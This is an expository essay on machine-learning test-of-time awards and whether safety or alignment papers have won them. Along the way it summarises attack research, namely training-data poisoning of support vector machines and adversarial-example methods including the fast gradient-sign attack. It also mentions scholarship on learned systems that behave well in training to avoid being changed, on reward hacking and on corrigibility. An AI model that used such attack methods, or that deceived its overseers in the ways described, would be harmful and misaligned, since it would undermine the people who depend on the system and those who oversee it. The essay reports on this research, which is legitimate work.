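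Mnih and colleagues, also mostly at DeepMind, did not need such a store. They ran several copies of the game in parallel, and because the copies were in different situations at any moment, the combined experience was varied. Each copy updated the shared network without waiting for the others, a technique the researchers took from *Hogwild!*, which won the NeurIPS award in 2020.

Their best version was A3C, short for asynchronous advantage actor-critic. The *actor* chooses moves and the *critic* predicts the total reward to expect from each situation. After a few moves, the program adds the reward received to the critic's prediction for the new situation, then subtracts the prediction for the old one to get the *advantage*. If the old prediction was 10 points and the reward plus the new prediction is 13, the advantage is 3, and the program makes those moves more likely. A3C beat the best previous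 results on a set of Atari games in half the training time, using one ordinary multi-core processor instead of a graphics chip. 雷峰网's *ICML 2026 时间检验奖现场实况* (2026), a Chinese report on the award talk, described it as the smallest innovation with the biggest impact.

In their award statement, Agarwal and colleagues emphasised A3C's role in the post-training of language models, but that role is indirect. The first chatbots trained on human feedback mostly used a different algorithm, PPO. John Schulman, first author of the PPO paper, was also first author of *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, which received an honourable mention in 2025. Like A3C, PPO uses an actor, a critic and an advantage estimate, and its inventors drew on A3C's way of collecting experience in short runs. A3C seems to have helped establish a family of methods that developers later applied to language models.

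### Disputes over credit

Mikolov responded to the 2023 award with a long Facebook post. He recalled that ICLR had rejected the first word2vec paper in 2013, despite accepting about 70% of submissions, and concluded that reviewers find it hard to predict a paper's impact. He also made a more serious complaint about *Sequence to Sequence Learning*, which won the award in 2024. He said he had the idea of training a language model on French sentences, each followed by its English translation, so that it could translate a new French sentence by continuing the text. He said he often discussed this with Ilya Sutskever and Quoc Le at Google, and that after he moved to Facebook, they published the idea without crediting him.

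The paper's acknowledgements omit Mikolov, though they name about a dozen people and thank the whole Google Brain team. But Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Le credited Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom with being the first to map a whole input sentence to a vector, and described their own work as very similar to that of Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues. Much of their contribution was making the approach work on long sentences, where Mikolov says his own version did poorly. They used a deep network with a form of memory and found that reversing the word order of the source sentence helped a lot. AIhub reports that their system scored 34.8 on a standard measure of translation quality, against 33.3 for a conventional system. Mikolov may well have deserved an acknowledgement, but several groups were working on the idea, and his account doesn't show that the winning system was his.

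Jürgen Schmidhuber's complaint about GANs concerns an earlier system, which he proposed in 1990. In it, one network acts and a second predicts how the environment will react. The second is trained to reduce its prediction errors, while the first is rewarded for causing them. In *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2020), he argues that this system becomes a GAN if the first network's action is to output an image and the environment's reaction is "real" or "not real". He also sees a close relation between GANs and *predictability minimization*, his method from the early 1990s, in which one network is trained to predict parts of another's internal code and the other is trained to make them unpredictable.

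Goodfellow and colleagues had answered the second comparison in their 2014 paper. They wrote that the contest between networks is the whole of a GAN's training, whereas predictability minimization uses it only to aid another task. They added that the networks compete over different things, and that Schmidhuber had described a quantity to minimise, not a game between two players. Goodfellow and Schmidhuber argued about it again in public at the 2016 conference. Schmidhuber has a reasonable case that his 1990 system used the adversarial principle before GANs did. However, he designed it to make a program explore its surroundings, and researchers learned from the 2014 paper how to use the principle to reproduce a set of data. Since the award is for influence, NeurIPS could honour that paper without deciding who first had the idea.

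### The reasons given in award statements

Sixteen of the 24 awards have a published reason of some kind, counting the nominators' comments at ICML in 2020. No reason has turned up for the other eight. These are the main reasons in the sixteen:

| Main reason | Number | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| Other people adopted it or built on it | 7 | Gaussian process optimisation, online learning for topic models, GANs, sequence-to-sequence learning, Faster R-CNN, Adam, A3C |
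| It opened up a research area | 6 | Poisoning attacks, fair representations, word2vec, variational autoencoders, DCGAN, DDPG |
| It performed better than earlier methods | 3 | Dual averaging, *Hogwild!*, AlexNet |
| It advanced theory | 0 | – |
| It reduced harm | 0 | – |

Another reader might classify a few papers differently. NeurIPS praised Faster R-CNN for its accuracy and near-real-time speed as well as for becoming "a backbone for many follow-up works", so it could count under performance. Theory was a secondary reason for at least three awards: those for Gaussian process optimisation, *Hogwild!* and variational autoencoders.

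The count of awards given for reducing harm, which is zero, depends less on such choices. Even ICML's 2023 statement, which mentions unfair AI systems, did not credit the winner with making any system fairer. Harm caused by winning papers also seems to have played no part in the reasoning. When Belgrave and colleagues explained the award for GANs, they wrote about the research and applications that followed and did not mention deepfakes.

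## Has a safety-related paper ever been honoured?

Test-of-time awards have recognised three papers on the failures and harms of machine learning. ICML honoured a paper on poisoned training data in 2022 and one on unfair decisions in 2023, and ICLR chose a paper on fooling neural networks as its runner-up in 2024. All three are safety research in the broad sense, but no alignment paper has won or been runner-up. Two papers on reinforcement learning are harder to classify, because developers later used similar methods to train language models on human preferences.

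### Poisoning attacks

People who design learning algorithms usually assume that nobody has tampered with the training data. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov pointed out in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) that this is a bad assumption in security, where spam filters, fraud detectors and malware scanners learn partly from material that criminals produce. An attacker can seldom get into the training database, but may still be able to get samples added to it. Security researchers collect malware from the web and from honeypots (decoy computers that attract attacks), and anyone can send a honeypot a specially designed sample.

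Biggio described the origin of the work in the award talk, which AIhub summarised. Between about 2006 and 2010, researchers had poisoned only simple models, mostly ones used to filter spam and detect network intrusions. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov wanted to know whether a stronger classifier was vulnerable too. They chose support vector machines because these were popular and had a solid theory behind them.

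Their attacker adds one example, x_c, with a false label to the training data, and chooses its features so that the retrained classifier makes as many errors as possible. The attacker can't see the data that the classifier will meet later, so a separate validation set from the same source stands in for it. The quantity to maximise is

L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ))

Here yₖ is the true class of validation example k, either +1 or −1, and f(xₖ) is the classifier's output after training with x_c included. An example adds nothing to the sum if the classifier places it clearly on the correct side of the boundary. It adds more the further it lies on the wrong side.

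Because f changes whenever x_c moves, an attacker would otherwise have to retrain the classifier for every candidate. The researchers avoided this by using the fact that, in a support vector machine, only the training examples on or within the margin, or on the wrong side of it, determine where the boundary lies. As long as the same examples keep these roles, a small move of x_c shifts the boundary smoothly, and a formula gives the size of the shift. The attacker can then calculate each step of the gradient ascent without retraining from scratch. The method also works for many classifiers with curved boundaries, and it produces an input that an attacker could submit.

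In the main experiment, each classifier trained on 100 images of handwritten digits to tell two digits apart (7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0). Biggio and colleagues then tested it on about 2,000 images of each digit. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack started from an ordinary image with a false label, which did much less damage before it was altered. The alterations also made some visual sense, as the lower part of the 7 had straightened to look more like a 1.

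These conditions favoured the attacker. One image was about 1% of such a small training set, and the results varied a lot between runs. The researchers also let the attacker know the training data. They called this generally unrealistic but thought similar data could serve as a substitute. They acknowledged another weakness, which is that the attacker chooses the label. Spammers control what they send, but recipients decide what to mark as spam. Spammers would also have to write a real email with the features the calculation called for, and nobody had a general way to do that.

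Other researchers soon worked on defences. *Curie* (2016) presents a filter meant to remove this kind of poisoned example before a support vector machine is retrained. Later attacks still treated poisoning as an optimisation problem, but added the constraint that the poisoned examples must get past the defender's filters. A survey from the year of the award, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), still discusses the original attack and criticises it for requiring full knowledge of the algorithm and the data.

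ICML lists the award on its website but gives no reason. According to AIhub, the committee judged that the paper had "initiated thorough investigation of the problem" and inspired significant later work. The University of Liechtenstein, announcing the award to its professor Pavel Laskov, wrote that the paper had ranked as the most significant of the 244 at ICML 2012. So ICML honoured the paper for opening a research area. Reducing harm is an unlikely reason, because publishing an attack makes systems safer only if someone else then builds a defence.

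The committee's other choices suggest that it had nothing against the topic. One of the two runners-up was *Building High-Level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, in which Quoc Le and colleagues at Google and Stanford trained a neural network with about a billion parameters on images from YouTube. That paper was much closer to the direction the field later took, but the committee preferred a paper on attacking a type of classifier that was already going out of fashion.

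### Fair representations

A program that learns from past decisions about loans or jobs will also learn the biases in them. Hiding sex or age from the program does not solve the problem, because other details, such as occupation, correlate with them. In *Learning Fair Representations* (2013), Zemel, Wu and colleagues tried to meet two standards at once. *Group fairness* requires that the protected group and everyone else receive favourable decisions at the same rate. *Individual fairness* requires that similar people receive similar decisions. Group fairness alone is not enough, since an employer could satisfy it by interviewing unqualified members of a minority in the expectation that they will fail.

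Three of the five researchers, Zemel, Toniann Pitassi and Cynthia Dwork, had proposed a framework for both standards with two colleagues in 2011. That framework required users to supply a measure of how similar any two people are, which was most of the difficulty, and it had no procedure for people outside the original data. The 2013 method learns part of the similarity measure from the data and can be applied to new people.

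It does so by describing each person in terms of a set of *prototypes*, invented typical individuals. The program gives each person a probability of belonging to each prototype, with higher probabilities for the prototypes most like that person, and only these probabilities go on to the decision-maker. Training adjusts the prototypes to make this sum as small as possible:

L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y

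- L_z measures unfairness. For each prototype, the program takes the average probability in the protected group and the average among everyone else, and L_z adds up the differences.
- L_x measures lost information, as the squared error when the program tries to reconstruct people's original details from their probabilities.
- L_y measures how badly the probabilities predict the outcome of interest, such as whether a borrower repays.

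The three A's are weights that the user chooses. With a large A_z, the program gives up some accuracy for equality between the groups.

Making L_z zero equalises decisions between the groups as well as descriptions. Each prototype has a fixed score, and a person's score is the average of these, weighted by the person's probabilities. For example, if two prototypes have scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and each group splits evenly between them on average, each group's average score is 0.5. Zemel and colleagues imagined that a regulator or other impartial body would build the representation, and that companies would then have to base their decisions on it.

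They tested the method on 1,000 German bank customers, 45,222 people in an income dataset, and 147,473 patients. The protected attribute was sex for the income data and age for the other two. They measured discrimination as the gap between the groups' average predictions. Compared with two earlier fairness methods and an ordinary classifier, their method reduced discrimination to very low levels while keeping fairly high accuracy, and it treated similar people more consistently. In the income data, no prototype's average probability differed between men and women by more than 0.0027.

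The researchers also tested whether companies could use the representation for a purpose its designers had not planned. They built one for predicting income, then used it to predict age. Compared with predicting age from the original details, this reduced accuracy by less than 7% and discrimination between the sexes by more than 97%.

Zemel and colleagues recognised that equal rates are not always the right goal. If one group is more likely to succeed at university, equal admission rates amount to a quota, so they called for a more general definition of fairness. Later researchers proposed several. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), by Madras, Creager and colleagues, again including Zemel and Pitassi, replaced the prototypes with a contest similar to a GAN's, in which one network builds the representation and another is trained to detect group membership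 from it. A different version of the contest suits each definition of fairness. But *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (2019) cites a proof that three intuitive measures of fairness cannot in general all be satisfied together, so people who want a fair system have to choose a definition themselves.

In its 2023 statement, ICML credited the paper with an influential role in creating the subfield of machine learning and fairness, and with introducing a wider community to group and individual fairness. This award, too, was for opening a research area. The chairs added that the paper had shaped researchers' views on "how to assess the effectiveness of the tools they develop". That is closer to a practical benefit than the reasons for the poisoning award, because researchers who measure unfairness are more likely to notice it.

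Both runners-up would have been more typical winners. One described an early method for learning from two views of the same thing, which the chairs linked to image generators such as DALL-E. The other described a way to automatically tune hundreds of settings in a vision system.

### Adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported two unexpected findings, one of them about the individual units of a network. Researchers had been interpreting a unit by collecting the images that activated it most, which often had something in common, such as a round stroke at the top of a digit. Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of units were just as easy to interpret this way. They concluded that the meaning lies in the whole set of activations and not in single units.

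The other finding made the paper famous. The researchers could take an image that a network classified correctly and make it give a wrong answer by changing the pixels so slightly that people could hardly see it. They called the results *adversarial examples*. To find one for an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that solved this problem:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

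‖r‖ is the overall size of the change, and f is the network's classification. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised a sum of two terms instead, the size of the change and the network's error when l counts as the correct answer:

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

They then searched for a value of c that made the change small but still sufficient to produce the wrong label.

This worked for every image they tried, on every network. One was AlexNet, the image classifier that later won the 2022 NeurIPS award, and they got it to label a series of unrelated pictures as ostriches. The average change was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than two steps on the usual 256-level scale. Random noise was far less effective. A digit classifier got all of its adversarial examples wrong, but it still got about half the digits right when random noise was so strong that people could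 hardly read them.

The researchers tested whether each network simply has its own random flaws. They split 60,000 images of digits into halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different designs, on one half, and network C, which had the same design as A, on the other. They then altered test images so that A misclassified them, and ran all three networks on them.

| Test images | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
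|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Smallest change that fools A (average size 0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same change, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Network C was trained on none of A's training images, yet it misclassified 43% of the enlarged examples. This matters for security because an attacker with no access to a company's network can train a substitute, find adversarial examples for it, and use them against the company's network.

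The researchers also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and multiplying them across the eight layers gives about 790,000, so a tiny change in an image could, in principle, have an enormous effect on the output. A large limit doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, but a small enough one would rule them out, and the researchers suggested penalising large values during training. They did not know how common adversarial examples were, but tentatively suggested that each is so improbable that ordinary tests never include one, even though almost every image has one close to it.

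Whether this was safety research in 2013 is debatable. Szegedy and colleagues treated adversarial examples as a puzzle about how networks generalise, and did not describe an attacker or a victim. They also tried using the examples to improve ordinary accuracy. Mixing them into the training data of a small digit classifier reduced its error to below 1.2%, from 1.6% with a standard method. Still, the main finding is that networks make unreliable predictions where people expect reliable ones, which is enough to place the paper in wider safety research.

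Other researchers soon considered how attackers could use adversarial examples. By the time of a 2022 workshop at AAAI, a general AI conference, adversarial examples existed for speech recognition, language processing and self-driving cars, and the workshop's organisers were worried about safety-critical applications. In its 2024 statement, ICLR credited the paper with having "helped spawn" research on both attacks and defences, but did not mention the finding about single units or suggest that networks had become harder to fool. "Helped" is accurate because Biggio and colleagues were already citing work on evading classifiers in 2012. Like the two ICML papers, this one was recognised for starting a line of research.

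### Trust region policy optimisation

ICML lists *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), by John Schulman and colleagues, as one of two honourable mentions in 2025. ICML's page gives only the abstract, so the judges' reasons are unknown. The method addresses a common problem in reinforcement learning, where a program improves its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, using experience gathered with the current policy. If one update changes the policy too much, that experience becomes a poor guide and performance can collapse.

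TRPO limits the size of each update. It looks for the new policy that maximises

E[ (π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)) · A(s,a) ]

while keeping the average difference between the old and new policies below a fixed limit. Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, and A is the advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected. If the old policy took an action 20% of the time and the new one would take it 30% of the time, the ratio is 1.5, and an advantage of 3 counts as 4.5. In its ideal form the method guarantees that no update makes the policy worse. The practical version uses approximations that lose this guarantee, but Schulman and colleagues found that it still tended to improve steadily on simulated walking, hopping and swimming and on Atari games.

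Enforcing the limit takes a lot of calculation. *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a later method, PPO, replaced the limit with a simpler device called *clipping*, but has less theoretical support. PPO stops rewarding changes in the ratio beyond a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. In the example, the ratio of 1.5 would count as only 1.2, so the program gains nothing by raising the action's probability further in that update.

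The connection with alignment is PPO, which developers use to train language models on human preferences. They first ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. PPO adjusts the language model to score well on those predictions, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, this way. Schulman, who worked there at the time, gave the final invited talk at ICML 2023 on reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to AIhub.

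TRPO was not designed for any of this, and its abstract is about robots and games. The same is true of *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the A3C paper that won the 2026 ICML award. Its abstract doesn't mention risk or human preferences.

### Whether enabling methods should count

The case for counting such papers is that alignment research depends on them. Training on human preferences was of little practical use until developers had a reinforcement learning method stable enough for large networks. Anyone who judges papers by their results has little reason to ignore a contribution because its inventors had robots in mind. TRPO is also directly relevant to safety because it limits how much a system's behaviour can change in one update. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic et al., 2025) built on this by reshaping the space of policies so that each update can choose only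 policies that satisfy the safety constraints. In experiments, the method broke the constraints less often and still earned competitive rewards.

This argument is hard to limit. Adam won the 2025 ICLR award, and developers use it or a close variant to train almost every language model, including on human preferences. If TRPO counts as safety research because alignment researchers used its successor, then so should Adam, most of the other deep-learning winners, and everything else that is useful for machine learning in general.

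Alignment researchers can also use more than one algorithm. *Direct preference optimisation*, introduced in 2023, trains a model on human comparisons without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Without TRPO, developers might have reached a similar result another way, perhaps somewhat later.

The judges' reasons matter most in determining what the awards recognise. When Agarwal and colleagues praised A3C's role in post-training, they were crediting it with making reinforcement learning work, and they would presumably have honoured it even if developers had used it only for mathematics and programming. Counting A3C as a safety winner would credit safety research with recognition that the selectors did not give it. It is more informative to list enabling methods separately and include only those fairly directly connected to an alignment technique.

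*Sequence to Sequence Learning*, which Belgrave and colleagues honoured at NeurIPS in 2024, is about machine translation, so it is neither alignment nor wider safety research, even though Ilya Sutskever discussed superintelligence in the award talk. He predicted that superintelligent systems would act as real agents, would reason, and would become less predictable the more they reasoned.

### The tally

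These are the figures for the 24 winners from 2017 to 2026 and the ten known runners-up:

| Class | Winners | Runners-up | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 0 | 0 | – |
| Wider safety research | 2 | 1 | Poisoning attacks; fair representations; *Intriguing Properties* (runner-up) |
| Enabling methods with a direct connection to alignment | 1 | 1 | A3C; TRPO (runner-up) |
| All other work | 21 | 8 | – |

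The count of zero for alignment research is the most certain, because none of the 34 papers has the stated aim of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The count for enabling methods is the least certain and would rise considerably if it included general tools such as Adam. A strict reader might also move *Intriguing Properties* to the last row, which would leave two safety papers.

ICML chose both of the safety papers that won, and ICLR chose the runner-up. None of the ten NeurIPS winners is about safety. The three safety papers appeared at conferences in 2012, 2013 and 2014, and no safety paper from 2015 or 2016 has been honoured yet.

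## Which alignment papers could have won, and which come up next?

Hardly any alignment papers have been old enough to win. The latest papers the conferences have judged are from 2015 at NeurIPS and 2016 at ICML and ICLR, when few researchers worked on alignment and they published much of their work elsewhere. The first strong candidate, a NeurIPS paper on learning from human preferences, comes up for the award in 2027. So does the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

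### Work that can never win

Some of the best-known alignment writing was never in the proceedings of the three conferences. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues posted online in June 2016, is a preprint, a paper shared without peer review. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, it turned philosophers' worries about AI into a technical agenda of five problems:

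- negative side effects
- reward hacking, or earning reward in ways the designers did not intend
- scalable oversight, or supervising a system whose work is expensive to check
- safe exploration
- robustness when conditions differ from those in training

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is also a preprint. It describes how training might produce a system with its own goal, and how that system could behave well during training just to avoid being changed. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues, appeared at an AAAI workshop and is about how to build a system that lets people correct it or shut it down.

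Posting a preprint does not rule a paper out, since most machine learning researchers post one and then publish the same work at a conference. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops for that year's meeting, and several are likely to deal with safety, but their papers are not eligible because they do not enter the main proceedings.

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected as much alignment writing as they could find and counted it by source:

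| Source | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Forum, an online forum for researchers | 2,138 | 35% |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 | 22% |
| Preprints | 707 | 12% |
| Wiki entries | 582 | 10% |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 | 8% |
| Newsletter summaries | 420 | 7% |
| Other full-length manuscripts | 372 | 6% |
| Books | 23 | <1% |

Only the preprints and other manuscripts, about 18% of the items, could also be conference papers. The comparison is a little unfair, because a forum post is usually a much smaller piece of work than a paper, and Kirchner and colleagues found that their collection had missed many recent preprints. They also found that theory and governance research tended to appear on the forum, while applied work on training AI systems tended to appear as preprints. The awards are therefore more likely to miss theory and governance research than applied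 work.

Some research can't win awards because it isn't published. Two volunteers compiled the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* in 2020 to help donors compare safety organisations. It notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment groups, no longer published its research by default. A donor who judged the group by its awards would miss the unpublished work, however good it was.

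Papers published at other peer-reviewed conferences are also ineligible for the awards at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), an early paper on systems that do not learn to resist being switched off, appeared at UAI, a smaller AI conference. Roytburg and Miller's collection includes about 1,600 papers from three specialised conferences on AI ethics, fairness and security.

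A planned journal could make more alignment papers ineligible for the three awards, because it would not let authors publish the same work at a conference. In *An Alignment Journal* (2026), its founders say that alignment research has no natural home. They argue that machine learning conferences overemphasise short-term capabilities, workshops filter poorly for quality, and forums give expert attention only to the most popular posts. The founders intend to give awards of their own, some of them retrospective.

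### The share of safety papers

Safety research was a tiny part of the three conferences until recently. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers the conferences accepted from 2019 onwards, based on their titles and abstracts, and found 2,328 safety papers. The last column below adds the year each cohort should come up for the test-of-time award.

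| Conference year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share | Award year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 2029 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 2030 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 2031 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 2032 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 2033 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 2034 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 2035 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 2036 |

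The study defines safety more broadly than alignment research but more narrowly than safety research as a whole. It includes 298 papers on adversarial robustness, but puts fairness and truthfulness in separate classes. The largest group, with 657 papers, is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Some topics that alignment researchers discuss a lot are almost absent. For example, only nine papers are about control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

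Roytburg and Miller found a similar figure using a different method. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for safety and ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches. They classified 2,874 papers (2.8%) as purely about safety and a similar number as purely about ethics. In the first study, safety's share over the same years was 3.2%. The agreement is partly luck, since the two studies covered different conferences and defined safety differently.

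Estimates of safety's share of AI research depend heavily on what counts as safety. Georgetown University estimated that safety made up 2% of all AI research, and 5% of papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. Those figures are far above the 0.3% to 0.7% in the table for the same period, so Georgetown must have counted much work that the other study left out.

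None of these studies covers the years whose papers have already been considered for test-of-time awards. But if only nine safety papers appeared in 2019, after several years of growing interest, there can't have been many in 2012 or 2015.

### Candidates in the closed cohorts

The oldest candidates are about *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries to infer the reward behind someone's observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the first algorithms in a paper at ICML 2000. Many rewards fit any given behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits all behaviour because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell therefore looked for rewards under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a clear margin.

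Pieter Abbeel and Ng avoided the difficulty at ICML 2004. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed, its lane and whether it hits anything. Let μ be the total of each feature that a driver accumulates over time, and w the unknown weights, with length at most 1. Then

|w · μ_learner − w · μ_expert| ≤ ‖μ_learner − μ_expert‖

If the learner closely matches the expert's totals, it earns nearly as much reward as the expert under any such weights, so nobody needs to know which weights are correct.

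Neither paper is among the known winners. In 2014 ICML honoured a different 2004 paper, in which Francis Bach, Gert Lanckriet and Michael Jordan showed how to combine several kernels efficiently in a support vector machine.

A second group of papers tried to use people's comparisons to learn what they want. At NeurIPS 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli had a program ask which of two short stretches of behaviour was better. At ICML 2014, Riad Akrour and colleagues used a similar approach in *Programming by Feedback*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) says both teams worked on much simpler problems than those that came later. Wilson and colleagues simulated the human answers, and Akrour and colleagues relied on hand-written features.

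Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel brought neural networks to the inverse problem in *Guided Cost Learning*, at ICML 2016. All of these papers are about getting a machine to pursue a goal that a person has in mind but can't easily write down, so they are alignment research on a generous reading. They are also robotics papers, and some of their authors would probably have described them only that way.

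The strongest candidate from wider safety research was *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, at ICLR 2015. It argued that tiny changes to an image can fool a network because their effects add up across many pixels. Suppose part of the network adds up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of about 0.1 or −0.1. Changing every pixel by 0.01, which is too little to see, in whichever direction raises the sum increases the total by about 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10.

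This led to a fast method of attack. Instead of searching for the smallest possible change, the attacker works out how the network's error depends on each pixel and moves every pixel one small step in the harmful direction:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(gradient of the error with respect to x)

Because this takes a single calculation, the researchers could produce new adversarial examples throughout training and teach the network to classify them correctly. This training cut the network's error rate on adversarial handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

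The paper started a large literature, but ICLR gave the 2025 award to Adam and named a paper on attention in machine translation as runner-up. The chairs called Adam the default optimiser for countless leading models, and attention a cornerstone of modern deep learning. Either choice is hard to fault for influence.

| Candidate | Cohort | Honoured instead |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, on learning from an expert | ICML 2004 | Bach and colleagues, on combining kernels |
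| Wilson and colleagues, on learning from comparisons | NeurIPS 2012 | AlexNet |
| Akrour and colleagues, *Programming by Feedback* | ICML 2014 | DeCAF |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* | ICLR 2015 | Adam; attention for translation (runner-up) |
| Finn and colleagues, *Guided Cost Learning* | ICML 2016 | A3C |

A thorough search would find more papers on learning rewards, probably dozens rather than hundreds. Papers motivated by the risks of very capable AI were much rarer. *Concrete Problems* came out in June 2016, after the submission deadlines for every closed cohort.

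### The coming cohorts

Assuming the conferences keep to a ten-year wait, these are some of the upcoming candidates. The competitors are a selection of influential papers from the same cohort.

| Award | Cohort | Safety-related candidate | Class | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | NeurIPS 2016 | *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Alignment | *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* |
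| 2027 | NeurIPS 2017 | *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | Alignment | *Attention Is All You Need* |
| 2028 | ICLR 2018 | *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* | Wider safety | *Graph Attention Networks* |
| 2029 | ICLR 2019 | *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* | Wider safety | *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, a refinement of Adam |
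| 2030 | NeurIPS 2020 | *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* | Alignment | The GPT-3 paper; *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* |
| 2031 | NeurIPS 2021 | *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* | Alignment | *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* |
| 2032 | NeurIPS 2022 | The InstructGPT paper | Alignment | The paper on chain-of-thought prompting |
| 2033 | NeurIPS 2023 | *Direct Preference Optimization* | Alignment | *Visual Instruction Tuning* |

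*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, treats alignment as a game in which a person and a robot get the same reward. The reward depends on what the person wants, which only the person knows, so the robot has a reason to learn it and the person has a reason to teach it. The person might teach better by showing the robot several options, including some they would not bother with alone, than by performing the task perfectly, which is what ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes they do.

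The paper is well known among alignment researchers, but others in its cohort have many more citations. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, is a stronger candidate for the same award from wider safety research. They proposed that a fair classifier should approve the same share of qualified people in each group, which answers the complaint that requiring equal overall approval rates amounts to a quota.

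### Learning from human preferences

The 2017 preferences paper is alignment research in the strict sense. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind began with the difficulty of writing a reward for tasks such as scrambling an egg, where a simple reward may produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. They connected this to concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems", and said that communicating our real objectives would be a significant step towards addressing those concerns.

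Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. A reinforcement learning program acts in a game or simulation and tries to earn as much *predicted* reward as possible.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict reward in a way that fits the person's choices.

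If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the model's probability that a person will prefer the first clip is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With totals of 3 and 2, for example, the probability is 73%. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings likewise gives the chance that one will beat the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible, while allowing for a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

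The researchers trained several reward models and mostly asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed. For reinforcement learning, they used TRPO for simulated robots and a close variant of A3C for Atari games. ICML later honoured TRPO and A3C, which are the two enabling methods in the tally of honoured papers.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, the method needed only 700 comparisons to nearly match a program that received the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, which the researchers generated automatically from the true reward, it did slightly better than that program. They suggested that the learned reward gives more credit for steps towards the goal. The seven Atari games were harder. The method learned a lot on most of them from 5,500 human comparisons, but never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing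 game, it beat A3C because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

The most memorable result was a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do a backflip. Nobody knew how to write a reward for a backflip, but people can recognise one. After a researcher spent less than an hour making 900 comparisons, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright.

The researchers also recorded a failure that alignment researchers still worry about. When people gave all their comparisons at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which made the rallies extremely long. People had to keep giving feedback as the behaviour changed.

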